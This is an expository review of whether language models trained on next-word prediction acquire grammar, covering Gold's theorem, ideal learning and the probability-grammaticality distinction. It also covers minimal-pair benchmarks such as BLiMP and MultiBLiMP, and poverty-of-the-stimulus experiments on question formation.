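In 1967, E. Mark Gold published a theorem that seemed to rule out learning a language from examples alone. Gold treated a language as a set of strings, without meanings or probabilities. The learner receives sentences one at a time, all from the same language, and after each one guesses which language in a known class they come from. The sentences may come in any order and may repeat, as long as every sentence in the language eventually appears. The learner succeeds if its guesses eventually settle on the right language and never change.

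Suppose the languages in a class differ only in how many times "very" may occur in "The soup is very good". One language allows one "very", another allows one or two, and so on for every number. One more language has no limit. A malicious speaker can defeat any learner that can identify all the limited languages. The speaker repeats the sentence with one "very" until the learner guesses that the limit is one. The learner must eventually guess this, or it would fail when the limit really is one. Then the speaker adds the sentence with two, waits for the learner to guess that the limit is two, and continues this way forever. The speaker eventually says every sentence of the unlimited language, but the learner never settles on that language.

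A learner that guesses early that there is no limit has the opposite problem. If the true limit is three, no sentence it hears will contradict its guess, and only a correction could. The same reasoning applies to any class that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite one, including even very simple classes of grammar.

Gold's theorem shows at most that a learner needs some restriction on the languages it considers, and this restriction need not be specific to language. Johnson (2004) sets out an argument for innate knowledge that people often connect with the theorem. It holds that if children get no negative evidence, an innate ability specific to language is the most plausible thing to stop them from settling on a language that allows too many sentences. Gold also suggested other explanations of how children learn, such as corrections that researchers had overlooked or some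 regularity in the order of the sentences.

The theorem also sets an extreme standard, because the learner has to identify every language in the class exactly, even if the speaker tries to mislead it. The speaker may repeat any sentence at will, so sentence frequencies carry no information. Chater and Vitányi (2007), in *'Ideal learning' of natural language*, replaced this speaker with a text drawn from some probability distribution that a computer could calculate. Their ideal learner prefers the hypothesis that gives the shortest encoding of the text, and it can learn from positive examples alone.

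Ray Solomonoff published the underlying result in 1978. It concerns the squared difference, at each step, between the probability that the ideal learner gives to the next symbol and the true probability. The expected sum of these squares is finite even for an infinitely long text, so the errors must shrink towards zero. The upper limit on the sum depends on the length of the shortest program that computes the true probabilities, so the learner may make more errors on a more complicated language. Success here means predicting more and more accurately, which is much closer to what language models do than settling on one exact grammar.

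In *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023), Kodner, Payne and Heinz object that Chater and Vitányi avoid Gold's result only by restricting which texts the learner may receive. This is true, but the restriction seems harmless because parents do not choose their sentences to mislead a child. Their more serious objection is that the ideal learner is uncomputable, meaning no program could carry out what it does, so the result does not show that learning is feasible. A real network searches a limited space by small steps and could miss a grammar that the text supports. Chater and Vitányi's result therefore removes a supposed proof that prediction must fail, but only experiments can show whether a particular network succeeds.

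Some nativists accept this much, including the linguist Roni Katzir, a prominent critic of language models as theories of human language. In *Why Large Language Models Are Poor Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, Katzir (2023) agrees that a learner with suitable biases could acquire the grammar that linguists describe from a large enough body of text. The dispute is then about which biases and how much text the learner needs.

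### How absence becomes evidence

A learner that tracks frequencies can draw conclusions from what it does not hear. Suppose it knows that verbs like "melt" often take an object, and therefore expects "disappear" to take one in 1% of its uses. It then encounters "disappear" 1,000 times, never with an object. If "disappear" took an object at the expected rate, the probability of this would be 0.99 to the power 1,000, or about 0.00004. If the learner initially thought it equally likely that "disappear" took an object at this rate or never did, it should now favor "never" by odds of about 23,000 to 1.

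Next-word prediction has this inference built into it. In a modern network, the probabilities of all next words add up to 1, so any probability given to an object after "disappear" leaves less for the words that actually occur there. Expecting an object 1% of the time adds about 0.0145 bits to the network's loss on each of the 1,000 sentences, or 14.5 bits in total. Each time, training shifts a little probability away from the object. In this way, failed predictions can partly replace corrections, as Elman had suggested.

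The same calculation explains how a learner that prefers short encodings can abandon a grammar that allows too much, a problem that Hsu, Chater and Vitányi (2013) address in *Language learning from positive evidence, reconsidered*. Listing "disappear" as an exception makes the grammar longer. If the exception adds 10 bits (another invented figure), it shortens the total encoding of grammar and sentences only after about 690 uses of the verb. Before that, the learner does better with the simpler grammar, even though it allows "she disappeared the ice".

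Absence is much weaker evidence about rare forms. If an allowed form is expected in 0.1% of openings, a learner would still see no examples of it in 1,000 openings 37% of the time. At an expected rate of 0.01%, this would happen 90% of the time.

It is harder to explain where the expected rate comes from. A learner is unlikely to hear any particular long sentence, so never hearing "What will Selim sell and his bike?" is not by itself evidence that the sentence is ungrammatical. It becomes evidence only if the learner groups the sentence with other questions that move one half of a phrase joined by "and" to the front, and notices that the whole group is missing. A nativist can reply that the child needs innate knowledge to form the right groups. Elman's networks did form some useful groups through prediction, such as verbs that require an object, but this doesn't show that a network will find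 every group that linguists consider relevant.

### Grammatical does not mean probable

Even if prediction teaches grammar, a sentence's probability is not a judgement of whether it is grammatical. Chomsky made this point in 1957 with "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and its reversal, "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless". English speakers recognise that only the first is grammatical, although neither had probably occurred before. Chomsky concluded that a statistical model would have to treat them as equally remote from English.

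That conclusion holds for a model that only counts the strings it has seen, but not for one that generalises over classes of words. Because Chomsky's own sentence is now famous, *What can language models tell us about language?* (Futrell, 2026) gives GPT-2's probabilities for a new one. "Flavorless sour thoughts dream angrily" has a probability of about 2⁻⁹⁰ and its reversal about 2⁻⁹³, so the grammatical version is roughly eight times as probable.

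Chomsky's broader point, that grammatical does not mean probable, still stands. GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a higher probability (2⁻⁴⁹) than the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" (2⁻⁵⁵), so no probability threshold can accept the second and reject the first. A better model would have the same problem, because English has infinitely many sentences and their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. If a model gives an ungrammatical string any probability at all, infinitely many grammatical sentences must be less probable.

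Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, turn this into a theory. They treat every string s as the result of a message m that someone wants to express, and of whether the person expresses it without error (g = 1) or with one or more errors (g = 0). Summing over all messages and both values of g gives the probability of the string:

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

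An ungrammatical string can be fairly probable if it is a slip in expressing a common message. For example, GPT-2 assigns a lower probability to "The moons emerge" than to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons.

### What minimal pairs hold constant

The remedy is to compare two strings with the same likely message, only one of which contains an error. Let P(m) be the probability of the message, ε the probability of an error, and K the number of different errors a writer could make at that point. In the model that Hu and colleagues use, the grammatical string has a probability of about (1 − ε) × P(m), and the ungrammatical one about ε × (1 − ε)/K × P(m). Dividing the first by the second gives K/ε, which no longer depends on the probability of the message or the rarity of the words it requires.

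"The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and "The keys to the cabinet is on the table" are a minimal pair because they differ only in the verb, whereas the strings about snails and crustaceans share almost no words. However, "is" and "are" are not equally common, so the usual solution, which Futrell and Mahowald describe, is to test both verbs after the singular "key" as well. A model that preferred "are" regardless of the subject would do well with the plural and badly with the singular.

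Hu and colleagues tested their theory on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. If the theory is right, the probabilities of the two sentences in a pair should rise and fall together, because both depend on the same message. They did, and the correlation generally weakened as the sentences became less similar in meaning. The gap in probability within a pair should also track how much worse people find the bad sentence. It did, although in Chinese the match between models and people did not clearly weaken for less similar pairs.

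When the researchers mixed all the English sentences together, probability separated the grammatical ones from the ungrammatical ones poorly, as the theory predicts. A randomly chosen grammatical sentence scored higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time, even after corrections for length and word frequency, while guessing would give 50%. Yet Hu and colleagues found that the same models gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability in about 80% of the minimal pairs. The gap is smaller than one might expect, perhaps because many of the mixed sentences came from sets of pairs and so had similar messages.

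Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, think minimal pairs make the models look better than they are. They started with 50 sentences such as "John was craving a glass of cold water" and changed the ending in several ways. "Water cold" breaks a rule of word order, "cold tears" is merely odd, and "cold laptops" makes no sense as something to drink. In all eight models, surprisal was higher for the nonsensical endings than for the ungrammatical ones. In seven of them, surprisal did not differ significantly between the ungrammatical and odd endings, and in the eighth it was higher for the odd ones. They compare inferring bad grammar from surprisal to inferring too much salt from a look of disgust, which works only if salt is the only thing that can be wrong with the dish.

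They are right that surprisal alone does not show what caused it. But Hu and colleagues' theory also predicts this result, since changing "water" to "laptops" replaces a common message with a very rare one, so the result does not show that the models lack grammar. The word-order test is also rather mild. "A glass of water cold" could continue with "enough to hurt", so the error becomes certain only when the sentence ends.

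Four of the eight models had received training beyond prediction. *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) distinguishes estimating a string's probability from predicting a good response, and these goals can conflict. That conflict does not explain the result here, because the four base models showed the same pattern.

### Correctness, likelihood and competence

In 2024, the linguists Danny Fox and Roni Katzir raised a broader objection, that language models have no distinction between correctness and likelihood, or between competence and performance. Competence is what a speaker knows, and performance is what the speaker does with that knowledge under limits of memory and attention. Fox and Katzir claim that both distinctions belong to "all the best theories of human linguistic cognition" (quoted in Müller 2025, *Large Language Models*). *Linguistics, LLMs,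 and the inference to the best explanation* (Katzir 2026) illustrates correctness and likelihood with four sentences.

| Sentence | Correct? | Probable? |
|---|---|---|
| Kim danced | yes | yes |
| The lettuce the cabbage saw absconded | yes | no |
| The key to the cabinets were missing | no | yes |
| The a dog saw | no | no |

People can judge separately how likely a sentence is and whether it is grammatical, while a base model outputs one number that mixes the two. In an example from Katzir's 2023 paper, GPT-4 was asked to continue "The little duck that met the horses with the blue spots yesterday". It preferred "are", which is likely but ungrammatical, to "destroys", which is grammatical but unlikely. However, GPT-4 was answering a question as an assistant, so this is weak evidence about learning from prediction. Hu and colleagues add that such questions underestimate a model's grammatical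 ability, because the model must also interpret the word "grammatical" or "better" correctly.

A network could represent plausibility and grammar separately and combine them into a single probability only when it predicts a word. Hu and colleagues' theory does not show that networks do this. It describes how people produce text, and its predictions should hold for any model that estimates the probabilities of that text well. Success on minimal pairs shows that a model is sensitive to grammar when the message is held constant, but finding out whether it represents grammar and plausibility separately requires looking inside the network.

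Katzir illustrates competence with the sentence "The mouse the cat the dog chased bit died". People stumble over it but can often work it out with more time, so they must know more than their first attempt suggests. When GPT-3.5 failed on a similar sentence, Katzir told it to think longer, and it failed again. Katzir concluded that a model's errors are always errors of knowledge. The GPT-3.5 result is now dated, since later assistants often correct themselves when they can write out intermediate steps, though most have had training beyond next-word prediction.

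Müller thinks it is a mistake to reject the distinction between competence and performance, but points out that some linguistic theories reject it and are still theories. Müller's own reason for denying that language models are theories is that even a perfect copy of a brain would not explain how language works. This objection matters less for the sufficiency claim, because a network could acquire a grammar without being a theory of one.

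Futrell and Mahowald observe that human judgements of sentences also mix grammar with memory, plausibility and word frequency. Linguists infer what people know of grammar from controlled comparisons of these judgements, and they can study a network the same way. To test whether a network knows more grammar than its errors suggest, one could relax a limit on its processing without teaching it anything new and see whether the errors disappear.

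## Tests of grammar in modern language models

Between 2016 and 2018, researchers began studying subject-verb agreement in ordinary text instead of artificial sentences like Elman's. They mostly used the LSTM (long short-term memory network), a recurrent network with gates that control how much of its previous state it keeps. The early results went against the sufficiency claim.

### Agreement in ordinary text

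Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, collected about 1.35 million sentences with present-tense verbs from Wikipedia. They trained one LSTM only to decide whether the next verb would be singular or plural, giving it the right answer each time. They trained another to predict the next word, and tested it by comparing the probabilities it gave the two forms of the verb, such as "write" and "writes". The network trained on verb number was wrong 0.83% of the time, and the next-word predictor was wrong 6.78% of the time.

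Both figures look good partly because most sentences are easy. An LSTM trained on number in the same way, but given only the nouns of each sentence, still got about 95% right. The hard sentences contain attractors, which are nouns between subject and verb that differ from the subject in number, like "cabinet" in "The keys to the cabinet are". In a sample of sentences with one attractor, the next-word predictor chose the wrong verb 32.6% of the time. A far larger one from Google, with about a billion parameters, chose wrongly 28.5% of the time. With four attractors, Google's model did worse than a rule that always picks the singular.

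Linzen and colleagues concluded that a network cannot learn agreement from next-word prediction alone and needs more direct training on grammar. Children get no such training, so this was serious evidence against the claim that prediction is enough to acquire language.

Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, trained LSTMs to predict the next word on about 90 million words of Wikipedia, less than a tenth of what Google's model had received. On the 2016 test sentences, their English network made far fewer errors than Google's and came close to the network trained explicitly on grammatical number. They credit a careful search for good training settings but did not establish which settings mattered. As when Elman's network failed to learn from complex sentences from the start, the problem seems to have been the particular network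 rather than the task of prediction.

Gulordava and colleagues also worried that a network might choose "bark" in "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark" because dogs bark and neighbourhoods don't. So they replaced every content word with a random word of the same grammatical form. "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds", in which only the grammar shows that "finds" is right and "find" is wrong. The LSTMs chose correctly in these nonsense sentences 74% of the time in English, 81% in Hebrew, 86% in Italian and 89% in Russian. A 5-gram model, which predicts a word by counting sequences of up to five words, scored between 43% and 62%.

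Italian speakers who took the same test scored 88.4% on the nonsense sentences, compared with 85.5% for the network. Some sentences misled both. For example, in a phrase that means "truly pedestrian orchard of rules", the Italian adjective should agree with "orchard", but both tended to make it agree with "rules". The English result is less certain because the test used only 41 original sentences and two constructions.

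Networks with lower perplexity also did better on agreement, in all four languages, as one would expect if learning grammar lowers the loss.

### Where the LSTMs failed

In *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, Marvin and Linzen (2018) built about 350,000 sentence pairs from templates to test rare constructions in large numbers. Their LSTM was the same size as Gulordava's and had nearly the same training. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each model, or people recruited online, chose the right sentence. The correct verb comes first.

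| Example | LSTM | 5-gram | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| The author laughs/laugh | 94 | 79 | 96 |
| The farmer near the parents smiles/smile | 57 | 50 | 85 |
| The officers that love the skater smile/smiles | 56 | 50 | 88 |
| The farmer that the parents love swims/swim | 50 | 50 | 85 |
| The farmer that the parents love/loves swims | 84 | 50 | 78 |

The chance-level score of 50% for sentences like "The farmer that the parents love swims" averages over very different results. The LSTM was right 83% of the time when both nouns were singular, but only 18% of the time in sentences like "The authors that the minister likes laugh", where the main subject is plural and the nearer noun is singular. It had not learned to match the verb to the main subject after a relative clause. Its accuracy also varied widely between verbs, which would not happen with a speaker who had learned a general rule. Even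 in the simplest sentences, it ranged from 100% for "is" and "are" to 60% for "swims".

In the last row, where the verb is right next to its subject, the network did better than people. Marvin and Linzen suggest that networks confuse the subject with whatever noun is close to the verb, while people confuse it with another subject. If so, the network was not making the human mistakes that the child-like version of the sufficiency claim requires.

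The LSTM did worst on negative polarity items, words such as "ever" that normally need a negative or similar context. The negative word must also be in the right place in the sentence's structure. "No authors that the security guards like have ever been famous" is grammatical, but "The authors that no security guards like have ever been famous" is not, because the "no" is inside the relative clause. The LSTM was correct on 41% of such pairs and people on 81%.

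Later models did much better on the same kinds of test. *Scalable Syntax-Aware Language Models Using Knowledge Distillation* (2019) reports that a newly trained model averaged 86% on the polarity pairs, compared with 41% for Marvin and Linzen's. Futrell and Mahowald show that when the subject and verb were separated, GPT-2, a transformer, gave the verb that agreed with the subject a higher probability in all but a few cases, whereas people are right about 85% of the time.

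### BLiMP

Agreement is a small part of grammar. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) covers twelve areas of English grammar, most of which appear in standard syntax textbooks. It contains 67 sets of 1,000 minimal pairs each. Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues wrote a template for each set and filled it from a vocabulary of over 3,000 words.

Twenty people judged five pairs from every set. An individual agreed with the intended answer 88.6% of the time, and the majority agreed with it 96.4% of the time. A model that reaches 89% has matched a typical paid participant, but the individual figure includes lapses of attention, so 96% is the better target for what English speakers know. The table gives the individual figure alongside results for three kinds of model.

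| Area | Example of a bad sentence | 5-gram | LSTM | GPT-2 | Individual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive pronouns | Many girls insulted herself | 48 | 92 | 100 | 98 |
| Subject-verb agreement | These casseroles disgusts Kayla | 60 | 80 | 89 | 91 |
| Filler-gap dependencies | Brett knew that many waiters find | 60 | 74 | 81 | 87 |
| Negative polarity items | The truck has ever tipped over | 46 | 52 | 79 | 88 |
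| Islands | Which is John fixing bikes? | 57 | 47 | 71 | 85 |
| All twelve areas | | 61 | 70 | 82 | 89 |

GPT-2 was nearly as accurate as individual people on agreement but not on islands, which are parts of a sentence from which a phrase cannot normally be moved to the front. Even on agreement, an attractor lowered its accuracy by 22 points.

Warstadt and colleagues retrained the LSTM and an early transformer on different amounts of text and extrapolated from the results. They estimated that both would need well over 10²⁰ tokens, more text than exists, to match people on islands and polarity items. But GPT-2 had already reached 79% on polarity items with roughly 8 billion tokens, so the estimate is weak evidence about how much text other networks need.

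### Scores of recent models

Two newer tests apply the same method to many languages. One of them, *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025), tested 42 models on 128,321 agreement pairs in 101 languages. The researchers made each pair by taking a real sentence from a grammatically annotated collection and changing the number, person or gender of one word. The base versions of Meta's Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) and Google's Gemma 3 (27 billion) scored highest, each averaging 90.2% across all the languages. In English, several base models scored above 99%.

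Güven, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *BLiMPPI*, tested polarity items in the same way, with 12,866 pairs in 33 languages. Gemma 3 had the highest average score, 97.9%. All twelve multilingual models scored above 98% on English polarity items, on which the 2018 LSTM had done worse than chance.

All these models date from 2024 and 2025. The method requires the probability of a whole sentence, which companies generally do not disclose for their strongest commercial models. Those models have also had a lot of training beyond prediction, but this does not seem to improve scores on the test. Jumelet and colleagues estimate that it lowers a model's score by about 3.3 points, and Gemma 3's average fell from 90.2% to 85.8%. So the grammar that this test measures comes from prediction.

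### Could word sequences explain the scores?

A model might get these pairs right without any grammar if the good sentence contains more common word sequences. Futrell and Mahowald point to *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023), which re-examined BLiMP. BLiMP does not explicitly control for how common the sequences are, so a simple model that counts them does fairly well on some of its sets. In the original BLiMP study, a 5-gram model, which is of this kind, scored 80% on irregular verb forms, such as "broke" against "broken", and 72% on which verbs take an object.

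The bias can raise a model's score through a shortcut, but it can also lower the score and hide some of the model's knowledge. One of Marvin and Linzen's sets contrasts the grammatical "No students have ever lived here" with the ungrammatical "Most students have ever lived here". Their 5-gram model picked the right sentence only 6% of the time, presumably because "most students" is a more common phrase than "no students". The LSTM scored 40%, although it often gave "ever" a lower probability in the ungrammatical sentence, because the low probability of the grammatical sentence's opening outweighed this difference.

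In the most useful check, Güven and colleagues split their pairs by whether a 5-gram model gets them right, which it does in about two thirds of cases. The multilingual models averaged 94.5% on those pairs and 87.7% on the rest. A model that relied only on the same short sequences would get all the remaining pairs wrong, so short sequences cannot explain the high scores. Short sequences still have some influence, though less in larger models. The gap between the two sets of pairs was 13.1 points for the smallest Gemma 3 model and 2.8 points for the largest.

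A model could still use other shortcuts. In both multilingual tests, the good sentence comes from an existing text, so a large model may have been trained on that exact sentence but probably not on the altered version. Template and nonsense sentences reduce this problem because few of them appear in any text. The LSTMs' success on nonsense sentences in four languages is hard to explain by memory or by word sequences. But that result covers only agreement, and Warstadt and colleagues warn that even a very high score on one construction does not prove that a model has the general rule.

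### How far the evidence reaches beyond English

The best large model averaged 98% on the tenth of MultiBLiMP's languages that are most common on the web, but 81% on the rarest three-fifths. Small models called Goldfish, each trained on at most a gigabyte of text in a single language, exist for 70 of the benchmark's 101 languages. They averaged 93.8% on those 70, slightly more than Gemma 3, which has about 200 times as many parameters. Güven and colleagues found that a Goldfish model got 92% of Icelandic polarity pairs right, while the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama got 68%. The large models' weakness in rare languages therefore seems to come mostly from how little text in each language they were trained on, rather than from prediction working less well for those languages.

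Some errors come from how words are divided into tokens, which has nothing to do with grammar. A model is more likely to choose the wrong form of a verb if the right form has more tokens than the wrong one.

The range of grammar tested outside English is still narrow. MultiBLiMP covers only agreement, and it leans towards Indo-European languages, partly because such agreement is more common in them. Even agreement must be tested carefully. In Turkish, for example, a plural subject can take a singular verb, so both sentences in a pair may be correct. Separate tests cover more complicated constructions in a few languages, with mixed results. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) notes that models scored as low as 17% on dependencies between distant words in a Japanese test, where guessing would give 50%. A score that low means the models were biased towards the ungrammatical sentence. *Right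 Tool, Right Job* (Wasserman and Beauchemin, 2026) reports 86% on a broad test of Quebec French for a model trained on only 92 million words.

### Filler-gap dependencies and islands

Fronted phrases matter more to the nativist argument than agreement does, because their rules are intricate and the relevant sentences are rare. In "I know what the plumber fixed yesterday", "what" is the filler, and the gap is the empty place after "fixed" where an object would normally be. A speaker who knows this dependency knows that neither the filler nor the gap can occur without the other.

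A single minimal pair tests only one part of the link between a filler and its gap. In BLiMP, all the models more or less succeeded when the bad sentence lacked a gap it needed, but failed when it contained a gap it shouldn't have. Warstadt and colleagues conclude that the models' success was not clearly based on this link, and they recommend a design that varies both the filler and the gap.

Such a design has four conditions, because the sentence has either "that" or "what", and the verb is followed by either an object or a word that shows the object is missing. The surprisals in this example are invented.

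| Opening | Surprisal of "the" (as in "the tap") | Surprisal of "yesterday" |
|---|---|---|
| I know that the plumber fixed | 2 bits | 9 bits |
| I know what the plumber fixed | 7 bits | 4 bits |

After "what", an object should be more surprising, and here its surprisal rises by 5 bits. A missing object should be less surprising, and the surprisal of "yesterday" falls by 5 bits. The filler-gap effect is the sum of these two changes, 10 bits. "Yesterday" is a rarer word than "the", but this doesn't affect the result, because each word's surprisal with "what" is compared only with the same word's surprisal without it. A network whose predictions were unaffected by "what" would have an effect of zero.

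Researchers test an island by putting the same verb inside a relative clause, as in "I know what the neighbour met the plumber who fixed yesterday". This is ungrammatical because the gap for "what" cannot be inside the relative clause. A network that has learned this should not expect a gap there, so choosing "what" or "that" should make no difference and the effect should drop from 10 bits to around zero. But the effect would also drop if the network had failed to retain "what" over a longer sentence. If length is not the cause, the effect should remain in "I know what the neighbour said the plumber fixed yesterday", which is also longer but grammatical.

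Wilcox, Futrell and Levy (2021) ran tests of this type on several next-word predictors. The models had learned that fillers and gaps are linked, that the link can extend over any distance, and that it depends on the hierarchical structure of the sentence. They also predicted gaps less strongly inside islands. Wilcox and colleagues present these results as evidence against the poverty of the stimulus for this construction. The island result is better evidence than BLiMP's low island scores, because the four-way design separates the dependency from other influences on a sentence's probability. However, predicting a gap less strongly does not rule it out, so the result does not show that the models would reject every sentence that people reject.

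### Parasitic gaps and across-the-board movement

Lan and colleagues chose two rarer constructions in which one filler has two gaps. "Which cake did Ana bake without tasting?" has a gap after "bake" and another after "tasting". Linguists call the second a parasitic gap because it depends on the first. The sentence becomes ungrammatical if "bake" has its own object, as in "Which cake did Ana bake bread without tasting?"

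The other construction is across-the-board movement. Speakers normally cannot move a phrase to the front from only one half of a structure joined by "and", so "What did Ana bake and Ben eat the soup?" is ungrammatical. But they can move it from both halves at once, as in "What did Ana bake and Ben eat?" A learner that has learned only the usual link between one filler and one gap will get both constructions wrong, because after the first gap it will treat "what" as already matched and predict an ordinary object where the second gap should be.

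In the first version of their study, from 2022, Lan and colleagues tested four language models on the rule about "and", and all four failed. They also found that networks trained on roughly as much text as a child hears did not adequately learn how fronted question words behave. When they added artificial examples of the two constructions to the training text, one of the models improved considerably. This suggests that the network could learn the pattern but that ordinary text contained too few examples of it. They tentatively infer that children also hear too few examples and must therefore bring some knowledge of their own.

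The experiment with added examples is a good one because it rules out the explanation that the network cannot represent such sentences. But the inference to children also assumes that no other general-purpose learner would do better with the same text, and these networks are only a few of the possible learners. The results do show that success on simple filler-gap sentences does not guarantee success on the complicated ones, which nativists mostly rely on.

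Much larger models now appear to handle parasitic gaps. *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4's judgements of these sentences were nearly perfect in English and closely matched expectations in Norwegian. This is evidence against the view that no amount of text could be enough. It does not rebut Lan and colleagues' argument about child-sized input, because GPT-4 learned from vastly more text, probably including linguists' papers about parasitic gaps, and then had further training.

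### Asking models for judgements

The GPT-4 result comes from asking the model about sentences instead of measuring their probability, and researchers disagree about whether that is fair. As Jumelet and colleagues recount, Dentella and others asked GPT-3 for judgements about grammar in 2023 and found its abilities lacking. Hu and others replied in 2024 that the same kind of model may do better when researchers directly compare the probabilities it gives to sentences, since it then doesn't have to interpret a question about grammar.

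Leivada and colleagues defend the questions. They argue that people find these easy, so people's answers are a solid standard for whether a model's abilities are human-like, and that models fall short in accuracy or give different answers to the same question. They also discuss a 2025 replication in which Goldberg and others stopped people from rereading the sentences. People made more mistakes, and the gap between people and models closed. Leivada and colleagues object that the restriction gives models an unfair advantage, because models have no comparable limit on their memory. Their objection seems right if the aim is to compare what people and models know, but the restriction makes sense if the aim is to compare how they process a sentence as it comes in.

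According to Jumelet and colleagues, Song and others found in 2025 that the results of asking a model whether a sentence is grammatical depend strongly on the model's size, and that asking works better than comparing probabilities for larger models. Hu's defence of probabilities therefore applies mainly to smaller and older models. Probabilities are still the better measure for testing whether next-word prediction is sufficient, because researchers can get them from a base model, which is trained only to predict the next word.

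Beguš and colleagues asked models to analyse sentences as a linguist would, for example by drawing syntactic trees. OpenAI's o1 did far better than earlier models. But OpenAI had trained o1 with rewards to reason at length before answering, so we cannot attribute its success to next-word prediction alone. Failure would also have been weak evidence that a model had not acquired language, since most people speak their language well but could not draw a syntactic tree.

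## Generalising to sentences that the training text left open

A large model may score well on grammar tests partly because it has probably seen many similar sentences in training. To rule this out, researchers can train a network only on sentences that fit two rules equally well, then test it on sentences where the rules give different answers. Its answers show which rule it tends to learn when the training text fits both, a tendency called its inductive bias.

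Most of these experiments use the two rules for English yes/no questions from the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, which put either the main auxiliary or the first auxiliary at the front. The rules agree on simple sentences but differ on "The boy who has talked can read":

- main auxiliary: "Can the boy who has talked read?"
- first auxiliary: "Has the boy who talked can read?"

Children rarely hear questions like the first one, partly because adults use short sentences with them. In *How poor is the stimulus?*, Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues (2023) report that sentences average 5 words in the North American part of CHILDES, a database of conversations with children, compared with 25 in Wikipedia. Lewis and Elman (2001), in *A Connectionist Investigation of Linguistic Arguments from the Poverty of the Stimulus*, note that the subject of such a question is nearly always a name or a word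 like "that", which leaves no place for a relative clause. Other sentences are also evidence against the first-auxiliary rule, such as "While you're sleeping, shall I make the breakfast?", which an adult said to a child.

Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama found in 1987 that children between three and five rarely follow the first-auxiliary rule. Their mistakes are usually of another kind, such as saying the main auxiliary twice.

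### A clue of two words

Lewis and Elman trained a simple recurrent network on artificial sentences, in proportions that matched those in speech addressed to twelve children. Relative clauses could follow an object, as in "does the little girl like the boy who is smiling?", but never the subject of a question. After training, the network predicted the words of "Is the boy who is smoking crazy?" fairly well. With "Is the boy who smoking is crazy?", its error jumped at "smoking", because it had predicted an auxiliary after "who".

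That jump is weak evidence that the network learned the main-auxiliary rule. Every relative clause in the training text had an auxiliary right after "who", so the network only had to learn that an auxiliary follows "who". The network also predicted an adjective after "Is the boy who is smoking". This is better evidence that it learned grammar, because no adjective followed a word like "smoking" in training.

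In 2005, Reali and Christiansen argued in *Uncovering the Richness of the Stimulus* that indirect statistical evidence in real speech to children is enough to tell grammatical questions from ungrammatical ones. One of their learners was a bigram model, which estimates the probability of each word from the single word before it. They trained it on 10,705 utterances to children under two, none of which was a question of the kind being tested. It chose the grammatical question in 96 of 100 pairs, although it had no representation of clauses.

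*Bigrams and the Richness of the Stimulus* (Kam, Stoyneshka and colleagues, 2008) explains how the model did this. "Is the little boy who is crying hurt?" and "Is the little boy who crying is hurt?" differ in only three pairs of neighbouring words. The table gives the model's probability for the second word of each pair, multiplied by 100,000.

| Question | First pair | Second pair | Third pair |
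|---|---|---|---|
| Good | who is: 134.84 | is crying: 0.04 | crying hurt: 0.03 |
| Bad | who crying: 0.04 | crying is: 7.18 | is hurt: 0.03 |

The small numbers cancel out, so the good question is about 19 times (134.84/7.18) as probable as the bad one. The whole advantage comes from "who is". But in the training text "who is" occurred only in questions like "Who is in there?", and "that is" only in sentences like "That is a rose", so the model had learned nothing about relative clauses. When Kam and colleagues repeated the experiment, these two word pairs accounted for 80 of the model's 87 correct choices.

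They then tested the model where this accident of English could not help, or helped less.

| Test | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Tied (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat of the original experiment | 87 | 13 | 0 |
| "Who" and "that" in relative clauses treated as separate words | 18 | 36 | 46 |
| Relative clauses that lack an object, not a subject | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Questions with forms of "do" | 49 | 51 | 0 |
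| Similar questions in Dutch | 32.5 | 55 | 12.5 |

These results show that the bigram model's success does not answer the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. A stronger learner might still succeed, but a model's preference for the right question is weak evidence against that argument until researchers have ruled out clues of this kind.

### Turning statements into questions

In *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018) had networks produce the question themselves. Each network received an artificial statement, followed by a marker that indicated whether to copy the statement or turn it into a question. During training, it formed questions only from statements that had no relative clause or had one on the object, for which both rules produce the same question. Statements with a relative clause on the subject appeared only in the copying task, so the training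 data included these statements but not the corresponding questions.

McCoy and colleagues trained 1,200 recurrent networks, 100 for each combination of six designs and two artificial languages. Even the best design got only about 13% of the crucial questions entirely right, so the researchers scored just the first word, which is enough to tell the two rules apart.

Only one of the six designs, a gated recurrent unit (GRU, a relative of the LSTM) with attention, clearly preferred the main auxiliary. All six chose the main auxiliary more often when the language had subject-verb agreement, which gives indirect evidence that structure matters. The random starting weights also had a large effect. Most LSTMs with attention chose the first auxiliary, but one that started from different weights was almost perfect.

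A network might prefer the main auxiliary for some reason peculiar to questions. *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (McCoy, Frank and Linzen, 2020) therefore also tested networks on changing past-tense sentences into the present tense. In "My zebra by the yaks swam", the verb should become "swims", to agree with "zebra", but a network that makes the verb agree with the nearest noun will produce "swim". The training examples again fitted both rules. All the networks that read sentences word by word made the verb agree with the nearest noun, including those that had preferred the main auxiliary in questions.

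Only one kind of network followed the structural rule in both tasks, choosing the right auxiliary 99% of the time and the right verb form 94% of the time. Its connections matched each sentence's syntactic tree, which the researchers supplied. When they supplied incorrect trees, the figures fell to 5% and 7%. McCoy and colleagues concluded that a learner may need syntactic structure built in, though they acknowledged that children might work out the right trees from intonation or meaning.

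### Questions learned from speech to children

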